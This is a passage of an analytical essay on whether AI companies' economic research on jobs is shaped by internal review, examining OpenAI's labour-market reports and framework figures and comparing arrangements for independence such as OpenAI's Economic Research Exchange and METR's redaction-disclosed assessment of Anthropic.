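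That is a larger distortion than in the invented example, and almost a third of the unfavourable trials contributed to it by how they were presented rather than by going unpublished. Turner and colleagues could not tell how much of the selection came from the drug companies and how much from authors or journal editors, who also tend to prefer positive results.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a broader review, found a smaller difference. It combined studies that compared drug and medical device research by funding source. Industry-sponsored research was 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Its methods were no worse on the usual measures of quality, so a reader can't safely infer from careful methods that a body of company research is balanced. Some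 of the difference may be innocent, since companies have good reason to pay for trials of products they expect to work.

Central bank economists are a closer comparison, because their employers have a stake in what they find. *Fifty shades of QE* (Brian Fabo and colleagues, 2021) compared research by central bankers and by academics on quantitative easing, in which central banks buy bonds to support the economy. The central bankers found larger effects on output and inflation, and used more positive language in their abstracts. Central bankers who reported larger effects on output also had better careers afterwards. Central banks that responded to a survey said their management was substantially involved in the research.

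These numbers can't be used to correct for bias in OpenAI's research. Success in a drug trial is clearly defined, while a finding that people mostly use ChatGPT outside work may be good or bad news depending on who is reading. Central bankers may also know things about their own policies that academics don't. Still, the studies show that bias of this kind is common among trained researchers, which makes the allegation about OpenAI easier to believe even before anyone looks at the company's own record. No regulator keeps a list of the economic studies that AI companies start, so outsiders have no such record to check.

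### Why a company would review research at all

Privacy is the clearest reason for a reviewer to remove results. Leaving out results for very small groups, as the ChatGPT study did, protects users whether or not those results make the company look good.

A breakdown of use by industry could reveal activity that a large business customer wants to keep private, and detailed growth figures could help OpenAI's competitors. According to Constantin, Brockman has said that OpenAI should be ready to sell shares to the public in 2027. US securities law restricts what a company can say before such a sale, so lawyers would want to read a paper about demand for OpenAI's products.

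Review also catches mistakes, and colleagues inside the company may be the only ones who can find errors in private data. A careful reviewer should have caught the misleading passage about work use in OpenAI's announcement of the ChatGPT study.

Finally, people may give OpenAI's conclusions more weight than those of an unknown academic. If the company published an early estimate that AI would eliminate most paralegal jobs, students might abandon their training and law firms might cut jobs before anyone had checked the estimate. That is a good argument for caution, but it applies equally to reassuring results. A government that reads too much into an early finding that jobs are safe may delay help that workers turn out to need.

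## What OpenAI has published on jobs and the economy since

Since Cunningham left in September 2025, OpenAI has published more than a dozen reports, papers and datasets on jobs and the economy. Several contain bad news for workers, so the company doesn't suppress the whole subject. But most of the bad news is about what may happen later, and the measurements mostly cover how much people use OpenAI's products.

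### The 2023 baseline

*GPTs are GPTs*, released in March 2023, is a useful comparison because it came out before the disputes over publishing. Its four authors had both people and GPT-4 label each task in O\*NET's lists by whether a large language model could speed it up. They called a task exposed if a model could at least halve the time needed to do it without making the result worse.

The labels distinguished tasks that a model could speed up by itself from those that would need extra software. If four of an occupation's 20 tasks are of the first kind and six are of the second, its exposure is 20 per cent on the narrowest measure and 50 per cent on the broadest. A middle measure counts each software-dependent task as half, which gives 35 per cent.

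On the middle version, about 80 per cent of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent were in occupations with at least half exposed. Better-paid work was generally more exposed. These were striking numbers for a company to publish about its own technology, but they rested on judgments about the models of early 2023, and most of the human labellers had never done the jobs they were assessing.

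### Policy papers and GDPval, autumn 2025

In the month Cunningham left, OpenAI published *Jobs in the Intelligence Age* (2025), which makes an optimistic case about employment from building data centres. It calls AI's physical economy "a jobs engine all by itself" and estimates that one very large data-centre campus would bring about $100 billion of investment and roughly 14,000 construction jobs. That is about $7 million of investment per job, and the jobs end when construction is finished. The estimate doesn't cover how the finished data centre might affect office work.

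A month later, OpenAI (2025) was more direct about job losses, writing in its workforce blueprint that "some jobs will disappear" and that "we should be clear-eyed about that". This is hard to reconcile with a blanket ban on the subject, though it is a general statement and not a research finding.

OpenAI released GDPval the same autumn to test how well AI does tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, engineering and journalism. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is now testing ChatGPT against humans in 44 different occupations*, professionals with an average of more than 14 years' experience wrote and checked the full set of 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Other professionals then compared AI and human work without knowing which was which.

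Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5. Graders rated Claude's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI therefore published a result that favoured a competitor and was unlikely to reassure the professionals involved. Both models are now more than a year old.

GDPval still provides little evidence about how many jobs AI will replace. Each task came with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model had one attempt. At work, people often have to find out what the client wants, notice that a file is missing, and revise the result after a disagreement. OpenAI linked the test to business demand in December 2026, when Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar reported that use of its most advanced models had grown faster where GDPval scores had improved more. This finding supports using GDPval to predict where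 businesses will use AI, but not how employment will change.

### An hour a day, December 2025

*The state of enterprise AI* combines OpenAI's usage records with a survey of about 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. The workers reported saving 40 to 60 minutes a day, or about 8 to 13 per cent of an eight-hour day, which would be a large gain if it turned into extra output.

People are not very good at estimating how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had slowed them down by 19 per cent. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current AI, but the programmers' mistaken estimate is a good reason to distrust self-reported savings.

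Even an accurate figure would not show the effect on jobs. If eight employees each save an hour a day, their employer gains eight hours of work a day. It could then produce more or leave a vacancy unfilled. OpenAI presented the saving as a benefit, but a survey of people who still have their jobs is unlikely to capture job losses.

### How the jobs framework sorts occupations

OpenAI's most direct study of displacement came out in April 2026. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, argues that exposure is too blunt to show where jobs will change first. The framework sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million US jobs, by asking up to three questions:

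1. Can AI do a large share of the work? If not, the occupation goes into the group with less immediate change.
2. Will AI probably reduce the number of workers needed? If not, because lower prices bring in enough new customers, the occupation may grow.
3. Could the work go ahead with much less human involvement? If not, the occupation will reorganise. If so, it is at high risk of automation.

OpenAI gave examples of each group in the post that accompanied the framework. The job numbers here come from applying the published shares to 148 million jobs:

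| Group | Share of jobs | Approximate jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 27 million | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 35 million | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| May grow | 12% | 18 million | Tutors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 68 million | Electricians, plumbers, roofers |

Richmond also gives a higher total of 153.7 million jobs, but that would add only about a million to the high-risk group.

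Bookkeeping clerks are an example of how the sorting works. AI can already do much of the work of recording transactions and matching invoices, so the answer to the first question is yes. The answer to the second depends on the elasticity of demand, which is how strongly customers respond to a change in price. Suppose AI cuts the labour needed for a set of accounts by 10 per cent and the price also falls by 10 per cent. If the elasticity is −0.5, an invented figure, customers buy 5 per cent more bookkeeping. The number of clerks needed is then 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945 times the original number, a fall of 5.5 per cent.

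With an elasticity of −1.5, customers would buy 15 per cent more, and employers would need 3.5 per cent more clerks (0.90 × 1.15 = 1.035). Employment stays the same at an elasticity slightly beyond −1. For bookkeeping, the lower response seems more likely, since few businesses would buy much more of it just because the price had fallen.

Richmond's last question is whether a person has to stay involved because the law or accountability requires it, the service depends on a relationship, or the work is physical. None of these reasons clearly applies to a clerk who enters invoices, so the job is at high risk. An accountant who takes responsibility for the result belongs in the group that will reorganise. Court reporters are among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but in most places the law still requires a person to certify the transcript.

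The 18 per cent figure leaves out much of the framework's bad news. Jobs that will reorganise also got a "yes" to the second question, and Richmond writes that employment in them may fall. Together the two groups cover 42 per cent of jobs, or about 62 million. That doesn't mean 62 million people will lose their jobs, because an occupation may shrink by a few per cent as people retire. But the result is more worrying than a reader would expect from the headline of Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026).

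### How reliable is the sorting?

Richmond took the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, using the broad version that includes tasks needing extra software. The scores were three years old by then. Richmond points out that AI can now train users and meet with managers in some formats, although these parts of a software developer's job once seemed safe. Some occupations in the safest group may therefore have scores that are too low.

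The judgments about whether each occupation needs a person came from GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's own models. GPT-5.4 or a smaller version was also used to estimate how much more of each occupation's output customers would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10 per cent. Richmond calls this response to price, known as elasticity, the "least directly observed" part of the framework and describes the estimates as largely consistent with published research. For teachers, though, the model's estimates range from −0.3 to −0.45, while the study Richmond cites for comparison found −0.72.

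This matters because a small change in elasticity can move an occupation from shrinking to growing. OpenAI's post also seems to classify some occupations differently from the report. It lists software developers among the jobs that will reorganise, but Richmond says demand for them is among the most elastic, which should put them in the growing group. It lists some health-care professionals as likely to grow, but Richmond writes that health occupations tend to get low elasticities. The first discrepancy makes the outlook worse and the second makes it better, so they look more like imprecise examples than an attempt to slant the findings.

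Richmond thinks the framework may exaggerate how far AI will replace people, because automating part of a job can make the rest more valuable. The old exposure scores bias it toward understating replacement. The four groups are a reasonable starting point, but the percentages look more exact than the inputs allow. In June, Richmond (2026) extended the approach to Europe in *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU*, asking which occupations and regions would change first.

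### Who is using AI for the high-risk work?

Richmond tested the groups against work-related messages that consumers sent to ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. The report gives two scores for each group: the share of working time on tasks that AI could affect, and the part of it that also shows up in ChatGPT use. Dividing the second by the first gives the last column:

| Group | AI could affect | Shows up in ChatGPT use | Second as a share of first |
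|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 90.0% | 23.8% | 26% |
| May grow | 72.4% | 22.7% | 31% |
| Will reorganise | 67.1% | 14.9% | 22% |
| Less immediate change | 27.4% | 6.4% | 23% |

OpenAI's headline result was that people use ChatGPT about three times as much for the high-risk jobs as for those facing less pressure. Most of that difference is because AI can do more of the work in high-risk jobs. After accounting for this, use is almost as high in the safest group. The test therefore confirms that people use ChatGPT where it is useful, but adds little evidence that the other two questions sort jobs correctly.

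In its post, OpenAI also changed the comparison, saying that use was three times as prevalent in the riskiest occupations as in the broader workforce. Weighting the four groups by their shares of jobs gives a workforce average of 13.5 per cent, so use in the riskiest occupations is about 1.8 times the average.

For the ChatGPT column, Richmond compared how often a task appears in messages with how much of the economy's working time it takes. If a task takes 2 per cent of working time and makes up 1 per cent of messages, it scores as half realised, whether people sent a million messages or a billion. The scores are useful for comparing tasks, but they are easy to misread as the share of work that people do with AI. They can't support Axios's report that workers use only a fraction of what AI could do for them.

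They also don't show that the workers in these occupations sent the messages, because Richmond matched tasks to occupations and did not observe any user's job. A message about invoices might come from a bookkeeper or from a shop owner who has decided not to hire one.

The second case may be common. OpenAI's *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026) reports that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to help plan, start, run or grow a business. Many of them probably could not have afforded an employee, so in those cases nobody lost work. But the title compares AI to someone the owner might have hired.

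### Early evidence on employment

Richmond next compared US unemployment across the framework's groups. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, unemployment in high-risk jobs rose from 3.3 to 3.6 per cent. It also rose by 0.3 percentage points in both the jobs that may grow and those that will reorganise. The largest increase, from 4.5 to 5.1 per cent, was in the jobs facing less immediate change.

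If AI had already caused mass layoffs in the most exposed occupations, the figures should have shown the opposite pattern. This is evidence against large displacement by early 2026, and it comes from a survey that anyone can check. OpenAI cautions in its post that the effects may appear first in hiring, entry-level jobs or wages.

Outside researchers have found signs of harm in those places. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported a similar split in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022,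 but total employment there had not discernibly fallen.

These findings and OpenAI's table can all be correct. Richmond assigned unemployed people to their most recent occupation, so graduates who have never had a job are not in any group. People who stop looking for work are not counted in the unemployment rate. The table also starts in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so it misses any earlier change.

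A large effect on young workers can also be hard to see in an average across all ages. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold eight of every 100 jobs in an occupation. If their employment falls by 19 per cent and nobody else's changes, the occupation loses about 1.5 per cent of its jobs. The effect on unemployment is smaller still, because some of the people who would have had those jobs will find other work or go back to university.

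The outside studies don't prove that AI caused the gap. Employers often cut junior hiring first when business is uncertain, and technology companies had hired heavily in 2021 and 2022. But the evidence of harm is strongest for young workers, and OpenAI's table doesn't show them separately, even though the survey records people's ages.

### The *Work at the Frontier* reports

In July 2026, OpenAI turned to the question of whether AI lets people do tasks that used to belong to other occupations. The first report covers more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT matched each message to one O\*NET work activity, much as in the ChatGPT usage study. The researchers could then compare that activity with the role the user had given when signing up for a business account.

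In OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, 61.5 per cent of messages concerned generic tasks such as email and scheduling, 21.8 per cent concerned tasks from the user's own occupation, and 16.8 per cent concerned tasks from another occupation. Excluding the generic tasks raises the last share to more than 40 per cent, but that figure depends heavily on how O\*NET assigns tasks to occupations. If a marketing manager has always built the team's spreadsheets, the study may still count a spreadsheet question as a task from another occupation.

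Axios reported that nearly 19 per cent of work requests crossed occupations at the smallest businesses, compared with roughly 16 per cent at larger ones. OpenAI says this is because small firms often lack specialists, which makes sense. A three-person company that uses ChatGPT to design a leaflet may have had no designer to displace, while a large company often has one. The study records who took on the task but not who used to do it.

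The second report, in September, followed about 6,200 workers from April to July. Tasks from other occupations that a worker had already tried rose from 13.1 to 25.9 per cent of their AI work, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI最新研究：打工“牛马”用上AI 工作不知不觉变多了？* (2026). Some of that rise probably comes from the measure itself, because the number of tasks a person has already tried can only go up.

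Workers who had used ChatGPT for a particular outside task had a 23.6 per cent chance of using it for that task the next month, compared with 8.4 per cent for similar workers who had not. This suggests that some outside tasks become habits, though more than three-quarters did not recur the following month. OpenAI suggested that jobs could broaden while their titles stay the same. Broader jobs may be more interesting, but they may also mean more work for the same pay, and ChatGPT messages don't record pay.

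The November report did include pay. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* study of freelancers used data from Upwork, an online freelance marketplace. Upwork is a good place to look for displacement because clients can stop hiring freelancers without laying anyone off. In its summary, OpenAI highlighted larger budgets for AI-related projects and "shifting demand", a phrase that leaves unclear which freelancers lost work.

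Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) found that, after adjusting for the type of work and the month, fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher for AI-related postings, but posted hourly rates were only 1.5 per cent higher. On hourly contracts, AI-related work took about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. Fixed-price and hourly contracts are separate groups, but together the figures suggest that the AI-related projects were mostly bigger and not much better paid by the hour.

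The comparison also covers only work that clients still advertised. If half of all translation clients switched to ChatGPT and the rest kept posting large projects, the average budget could rise while translators lost most of their income. OpenAI's findings on demand therefore matter more to freelancers than its findings on budgets.

Two other sets of reports were more closely tied to OpenAI's products. In June, OpenAI described its own staff's move from ChatGPT to Codex, its coding agent, as evidence of how agents change work, though its employees are far from typical workers. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* introduced the two August studies of business customers and used them to set out an agenda, starting with connecting agents to company tools.

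### Data on 165 activities

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released figures on how consumers use ChatGPT for 165 kinds of work activity. *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) covers nearly 100 countries, and OpenAI invites researchers to combine the data with other economic indicators. For example, an economist could check whether marketing employment fell in countries where people began using ChatGPT more for marketing content.

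This release has no headline finding about jobs, but it may be more useful to outsiders than the reports that have one, because they can use it to study questions OpenAI didn't choose. The data contains totals by activity and country, but not the employer records needed to study hiring. The 165 activities are about half the number available to the classifier in the ChatGPT usage study, and researchers can't study the missing ones.

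### The Intelligence Age essays

OpenAI started a series of essays called Intelligence Age on 20 August 2026. Asirvatham and Mokski describe it as a platform for "independent voices", but they and Dean Ball, who have all written for it, work at OpenAI. Ball, the company's head of Strategic Futures, wrote the introduction and an essay in November. Asirvatham and Mokski wrote the essays of 1 and 28 October listed on OpenAI's page for the series.

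The essays address longer-run questions than the reports. In the first, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI员工长文：AI 时代的文明岔路*, Asirvatham and Mokski argue that good ideas are worth little without the laboratories, factories and institutions to carry them out. If AI produces ideas faster than people can test them, carrying them out becomes the bottleneck. They still see a place for people, partly because different people explore different things. In the second, they ask whether AI will give workers more or less control and whether pay will become more unequal.

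These are arguments rather than new measurements, so readers can judge them without company data. The two authors' October essays and Ball's lecture each also raise issues that a cautious company might prefer to leave alone. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) discusses how people can keep control of their institutions as AI becomes more capable, and notes that the views are not necessarily OpenAI's.

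A disclaimer like that can give employees room to write about uncomfortable subjects, and it lets the company publish their concerns without endorsing them. But OpenAI has also issued some warnings in its own name. In *The Participation Economy*, it writes that incomes could diverge if some workers direct AI agents while others work under them, and that established routes into professions may erode.

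### Testing the charge against the record

Outsiders can check some of this work much more easily than the rest:

| Publication | What outsiders can examine | What they can't |
|---|---|---|
| *GPTs are GPTs* | Task lists, labelling instructions and exposure scores | Little of importance |
| GDPval | 220 sample tasks | The other 1,100 tasks |
| *The state of enterprise AI* | Published averages | Individual survey answers and usage records |
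| Richmond's jobs framework | Exposure scores, O\*NET and the unemployment survey | The ChatGPT messages behind the usage scores |
| OpenAI's studies of tasks crossing occupations | Published shares | Messages and users' job details |
| OpenAI's freelance study | Published results | Upwork's contract records |
| OpenAI's data on 165 activities | Downloadable totals | The messages behind them |

OpenAI has published work on displacement that a company determined to hide the subject would not have released. It put 27 million jobs in a high-risk group, and it released a test in which a rival's AI nearly matched human professionals. The jobs framework came out about four months after the WIRED article. The criticism may have made OpenAI more willing to publish it, though the work may already have been under way.

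The favourable findings may also be right. OpenAI's conclusion that unemployment had not risen most in exposed jobs agrees with the Stanford and French research, which found no general collapse in employment. The company had a commercial reason to welcome that result, but so far the outside evidence mostly supports it. The weaker parts of OpenAI's account usually leave out a group needed for comparison, such as young workers in the unemployment table or the specialists whose tasks moved to someone else.

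None of this shows what OpenAI left unpublished. Jasmine Sun's sources said Chris Lehane killed or sidelined projects including one on long-run economic forecasting. The jobs framework covers only the next few years, and OpenAI has discussed the more distant future mostly in essays and policy papers. That fits the allegation, but also Richmond's simpler explanation that nobody can forecast the labour market far ahead with much confidence.

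## Ways to make company research more independent

If Cunningham's reported concern was fair, OpenAI can't answer it just by producing more papers, because the same people would still decide which ones come out. Several existing arrangements move at least part of that decision elsewhere:

| Arrangement | Who picks the question | Who holds the data | Who can stop or change a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
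| A company's own economists | The company | The company | The company |
| OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange | Outside economists propose, OpenAI selects | OpenAI | OpenAI reviews papers, but has not set out whether it can block one |
| OpenAI's Economists in Residence | The economist, at least in part | OpenAI | OpenAI has not set out the terms |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | METR, on a subject Anthropic agreed to open up | Anthropic | Anthropic can redact but not veto |
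| Public data | Anyone | Anyone who downloads it | Nobody, once the data are out |

### The Economic Research Exchange

OpenAI launched the Exchange on 8 June to support projects by outside economists, with the goal of "credible, independent evidence" on AI's effects (OpenAI, 2026). The first group, announced in August, has 19 researchers from universities including Chicago, Yale and Berkeley, working on 14 projects.

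OpenAI's (2026) request for proposals listed ten subjects, including some that could easily produce bad news, such as which occupations are losing work to AI, how AI changes hiring and pay, and who is not benefiting. A company determined to avoid the subject of job losses would be unlikely to invite professors to study it. Economists design the studies and could propose subjects that were not on the list, but OpenAI decides which studies get data, and it scored proposals partly on their relevance to its own team's priorities.

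OpenAI shares the data under a non-disclosure agreement and never includes conversations. That protects users, but visiting economists can't read a sample of messages to check whether OpenAI's classifiers labelled them correctly. OpenAI gives priority to researchers who have unusual data of their own, which may be the programme's most promising feature. An economist with payroll records, for example, might be able to combine them with OpenAI's usage figures and see whether hiring fell where ChatGPT use grew.

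Each project gets $25,000 for the lead researchers and $7,500 a month for an assistant. If the monthly payments last for the whole project, a six-month study costs OpenAI $70,000 and a one-year study $115,000. Established professors probably care less about the money than about getting another dataset. A researcher who hopes to get more data later has a reason to keep OpenAI happy, even if the contract completely protects the current paper.

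The terms are weakest on publication. Researchers keep their independence in design and analysis, but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says the purpose is to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". "Appropriate context" is much more open to argument than the other three. If a study found that firms cut junior hiring after adopting ChatGPT, a reviewer might reasonably ask the economist to mention that total employment rose. But the request for proposals sets no deadline for the review and provides no way to settle disagreements, so the reviewer might also keep asking for more context until the paper was out of date.

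Projects also don't have to lead to a public paper. Each must produce something in writing, but a memo is enough. OpenAI calls all these terms preliminary and says a signed agreement sets the binding ones, so the researchers may have negotiated stronger rights.

The part-time Economists in Residence, who lead their own projects, are closer to the company. OpenAI names three: Annie Liang of Northwestern, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School. All have university posts, so they depend less on OpenAI for their careers than full-time employees do. But OpenAI's description of the programme includes no terms for data access or pre-publication review. If residents' papers go through the same approval as employees' papers, the programme brings in outside expertise but gives no one outside OpenAI a say over what is published.

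### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic and Google run their economic research in-house, so in principle they have the same conflict of interest as OpenAI. Jack Clark argues that Anthropic's research is useful even when its findings about AI are negative. That is a good attitude, but unlike a rule, it wouldn't bind a later manager who disagreed. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher, told Tiku that Anthropic had openly shared data on how people use Claude, which is better evidence than a statement of intent.

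Anthropic has also discussed severe job losses in public. According to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*, a newsletter on AI economics, the company published a policy framework with three scenarios. Unemployment is around 5 per cent in the mildest, reaches 10 per cent in the second, and passes every historical peak in the third, for which Anthropic suggests payments closer to a universal basic income. The company would support slowing AI development if workers were losing jobs faster than the economy could adjust, provided the slowdown applied to every firm.

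This is a set of proposals, not a finding, but it suggests that "negative" news means something different at each company. Warnings that AI may take many jobs also imply that the product is powerful. In July 2026, Anthropic ran an advertisement in which a voice asked what work would mean if AI took almost all the jobs. A study that found Anthropic's customers had gained nothing from Claude would be more awkward for the company to publish than one with a message like the advertisement's, so it would be a harder test of Clark's principle.

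Google's reassuring July 2026 report on AI and work came out on the same day as a Pew survey in which 49 per cent of Americans were "very concerned" about AI's role in the economy. A Google spokesperson said society needs more research so decision-makers can respond to what is happening. But Google chose the question and held the records. Its report was about usage, so, like OpenAI's studies, it could not easily detect people whose employers had stopped needing them. Tiku's article covers both companies' research but does not report who at either one can stop a paper.

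### What METR was allowed to tell readers

METR has tried a different arrangement with Anthropic. It concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which has little to do with jobs, but the publication terms could apply just as well to a study of employment.

The early terms for outside review were weak. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows.

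Anthropic announced better terms in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave a METR team access similar to an employee's and gave up the veto, but kept the right to make narrow redactions. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

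The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended heavily on it. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

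The November team had better terms than Jurkovic and colleagues, but its study was more heavily redacted. This makes sense because the team saw far more of Anthropic's secrets, while Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from the company's internal risk report. Counting redactions is therefore a poor way to compare two studies' independence.

Disclosing redactions tells readers how much they are taking on trust and lets them ask for what is missing. A committee of British MPs requested the unredacted report on 27 November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused a week later because the material could speed up other AI developers, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied the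 same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the evidence but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to Parliament in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. If METR had left the evidence out without saying so, the MPs would not have known to ask for it.

But readers who are told that evidence is missing still can't check it. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently. The public evidence also leaves plenty of room for disagreement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the analysis. A reader who doesn't trust METR's main estimate could therefore defend almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling.

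In September 2026, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't rest on opaque expert judgment. She works at METR but was giving her own views, and her objection applies to METR's report as well as Anthropic's.

A report with no redactions can still rest on evidence that outsiders cannot see, because some selection happens before there is anything to redact. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had no specific redactions to comment on in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. But the report relied substantially on private tests and a staff survey that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate.

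Wording can differ between the private and public versions of a report too. Anthropic's public report of August 2026 stated that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely lower, but that a factor above two seemed plausible. No black bar in the public version marked the missing doubt. METR could catch the change because it had read both versions, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

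OpenAI has accepted something similar for safety research. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of the redacted material affected the conclusions. OpenAI's request for proposals for the Exchange gives economists no equivalent right. Adding one would burden the company little if its reviewers mostly correct errors and protect privacy.

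### Public data, registration and a right to publish

METR's disclosure rule worked because METR published a report and could attach the notice to it. If a company drops a whole study that nobody outside the company has heard of, there is no report to attach a notice to.

Public data avoid this problem, since OpenAI can't block a paper by someone who needs nothing more from the company. OpenAI released ChatGPT usage figures in October 2026, and releasing the data on Cunningham's list would add to what economists can use freely. But the most useful records, such as those linking individual workers' AI use to their pay, are too private to publish. Economists will need controlled access to those records, which will require a contract.

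Registration would help outsiders see which studies are missing. Before looking at the results, researchers post a dated public entry with their question, data and main measure. If no paper follows, anyone can ask why. Take the invented company that finished 20 studies and released 12, three of them unfavourable. With a register, readers would know that eight studies were missing:

- if all eight were favourable, the unfavourable share would be 3 out of 20, or 15 per cent;
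- if all eight were unfavourable, it would be 11 out of 20, or 55 per cent.

The register stops readers from treating the 25 per cent they see as a safe estimate, although it doesn't reveal the true figure of 50 per cent. It also makes it harder to switch measures after seeing the results, for example by planning to study hiring and then reporting time saved.

The Exchange already has a milestone called "design lock", at which researchers presumably settle their methods. OpenAI could turn this into registration by publishing each locked design. The request for proposals requires no public entry, so the milestone helps OpenAI manage a project without showing outsiders what to expect from it.

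Registration is easier to cheat with existing company records than with a new experiment. An economist who already has the ChatGPT data can run the analysis first and register the study only if the result is welcome. A log of data requests would make that harder. The ChatGPT usage study came close to having one, because an outside vendor held the employment records and ran only pre-approved queries. If the vendor published the date and purpose of each query, outsiders could compare the queries with the published papers. Some good research begins with unplanned exploration, and a register should allow it if the authors label it as exploratory.

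A register shows when a paper is missing, but researchers need a fixed right to publish it. A contract might give OpenAI 45 days to identify personal data, customers' secrets or legal problems, with an outside referee to settle disputes. The economist could then publish whether or not the company liked the conclusion, and OpenAI could write a reply.

This would fail if the permitted reasons for removing material were too broad. Anthropic could not veto METR's report, but readers still did not see most of the best evidence. A company could also honour the contract and then refuse the economist's next request for data, or choose less controversial projects from the start. Having an independent panel handle applications would reduce that risk, but the company would still decide how much data to offer the panel.

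Contracts with professors would not have covered Cunningham, who was an employee. Companies are unlikely to let staff publish whatever they want about confidential data, but they could promise to list every finished study they decline to release, with a general reason such as privacy or commercial secrecy. Employees would then have less need to choose between staying quiet and talking to a reporter.

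Governments could go further by demanding evidence or collecting it themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for material including the full METR report. To study employment, regular data collection would be more useful than an occasional subpoena. Anthropic's policy framework calls for a dedicated government unit to analyse AI's economic effects. Such a unit could choose its own questions and, if the law allowed, combine companies' usage records with tax or payroll data. It would also face political pressure, since a government, like a company, may not welcome bad news about jobs.

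### Hiring the people who would check the work

All these arrangements need economists who understand AI and don't work for the companies. Between May and July 2026, Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago, while Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who co-wrote one of the wage forecasts Cunningham cites. All three are on leave from their universities. Kinder expects such hires to push for more data. But she told Tiku it would be a loss if they couldn't speak freely, because there isn't "an endless bench" of experts whom the public trusts.

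Brad Carson, who chairs a political group backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms, compared the situation to working for Exxon, which would not let employees write whatever they wanted about climate change. He said former academics had sent him policy papers that their tech employers would not let them publish. He declined to name the firms, so his account supports the general worry but can't be counted as evidence about OpenAI.

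The effect may also reach people who never take a job at an AI company. Stephen Casper of Harvard's Kennedy School, who has pledged not to work for a big technology company, said that most people on his former floor at MIT had some idea of working at Anthropic in the future. A researcher with that in mind might avoid writing a paper hostile to the company, even if nobody asked them to. Even Casper would consider AI company money that came through a third party, because federal science funding has become so uncertain.

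The companies reply that they have the best evidence, so good economists should work for them. OpenAI's economists say in their newsletter that AI is hard to measure with traditional tools because each new model expands what people can use it for, and that they have "a wealth of data" on what is happening in real time. Chatterji has written that publishing quickly helps policymakers act while they still have decisions to make. Outside researchers who wait for official statistics may well be too late to inform those decisions.

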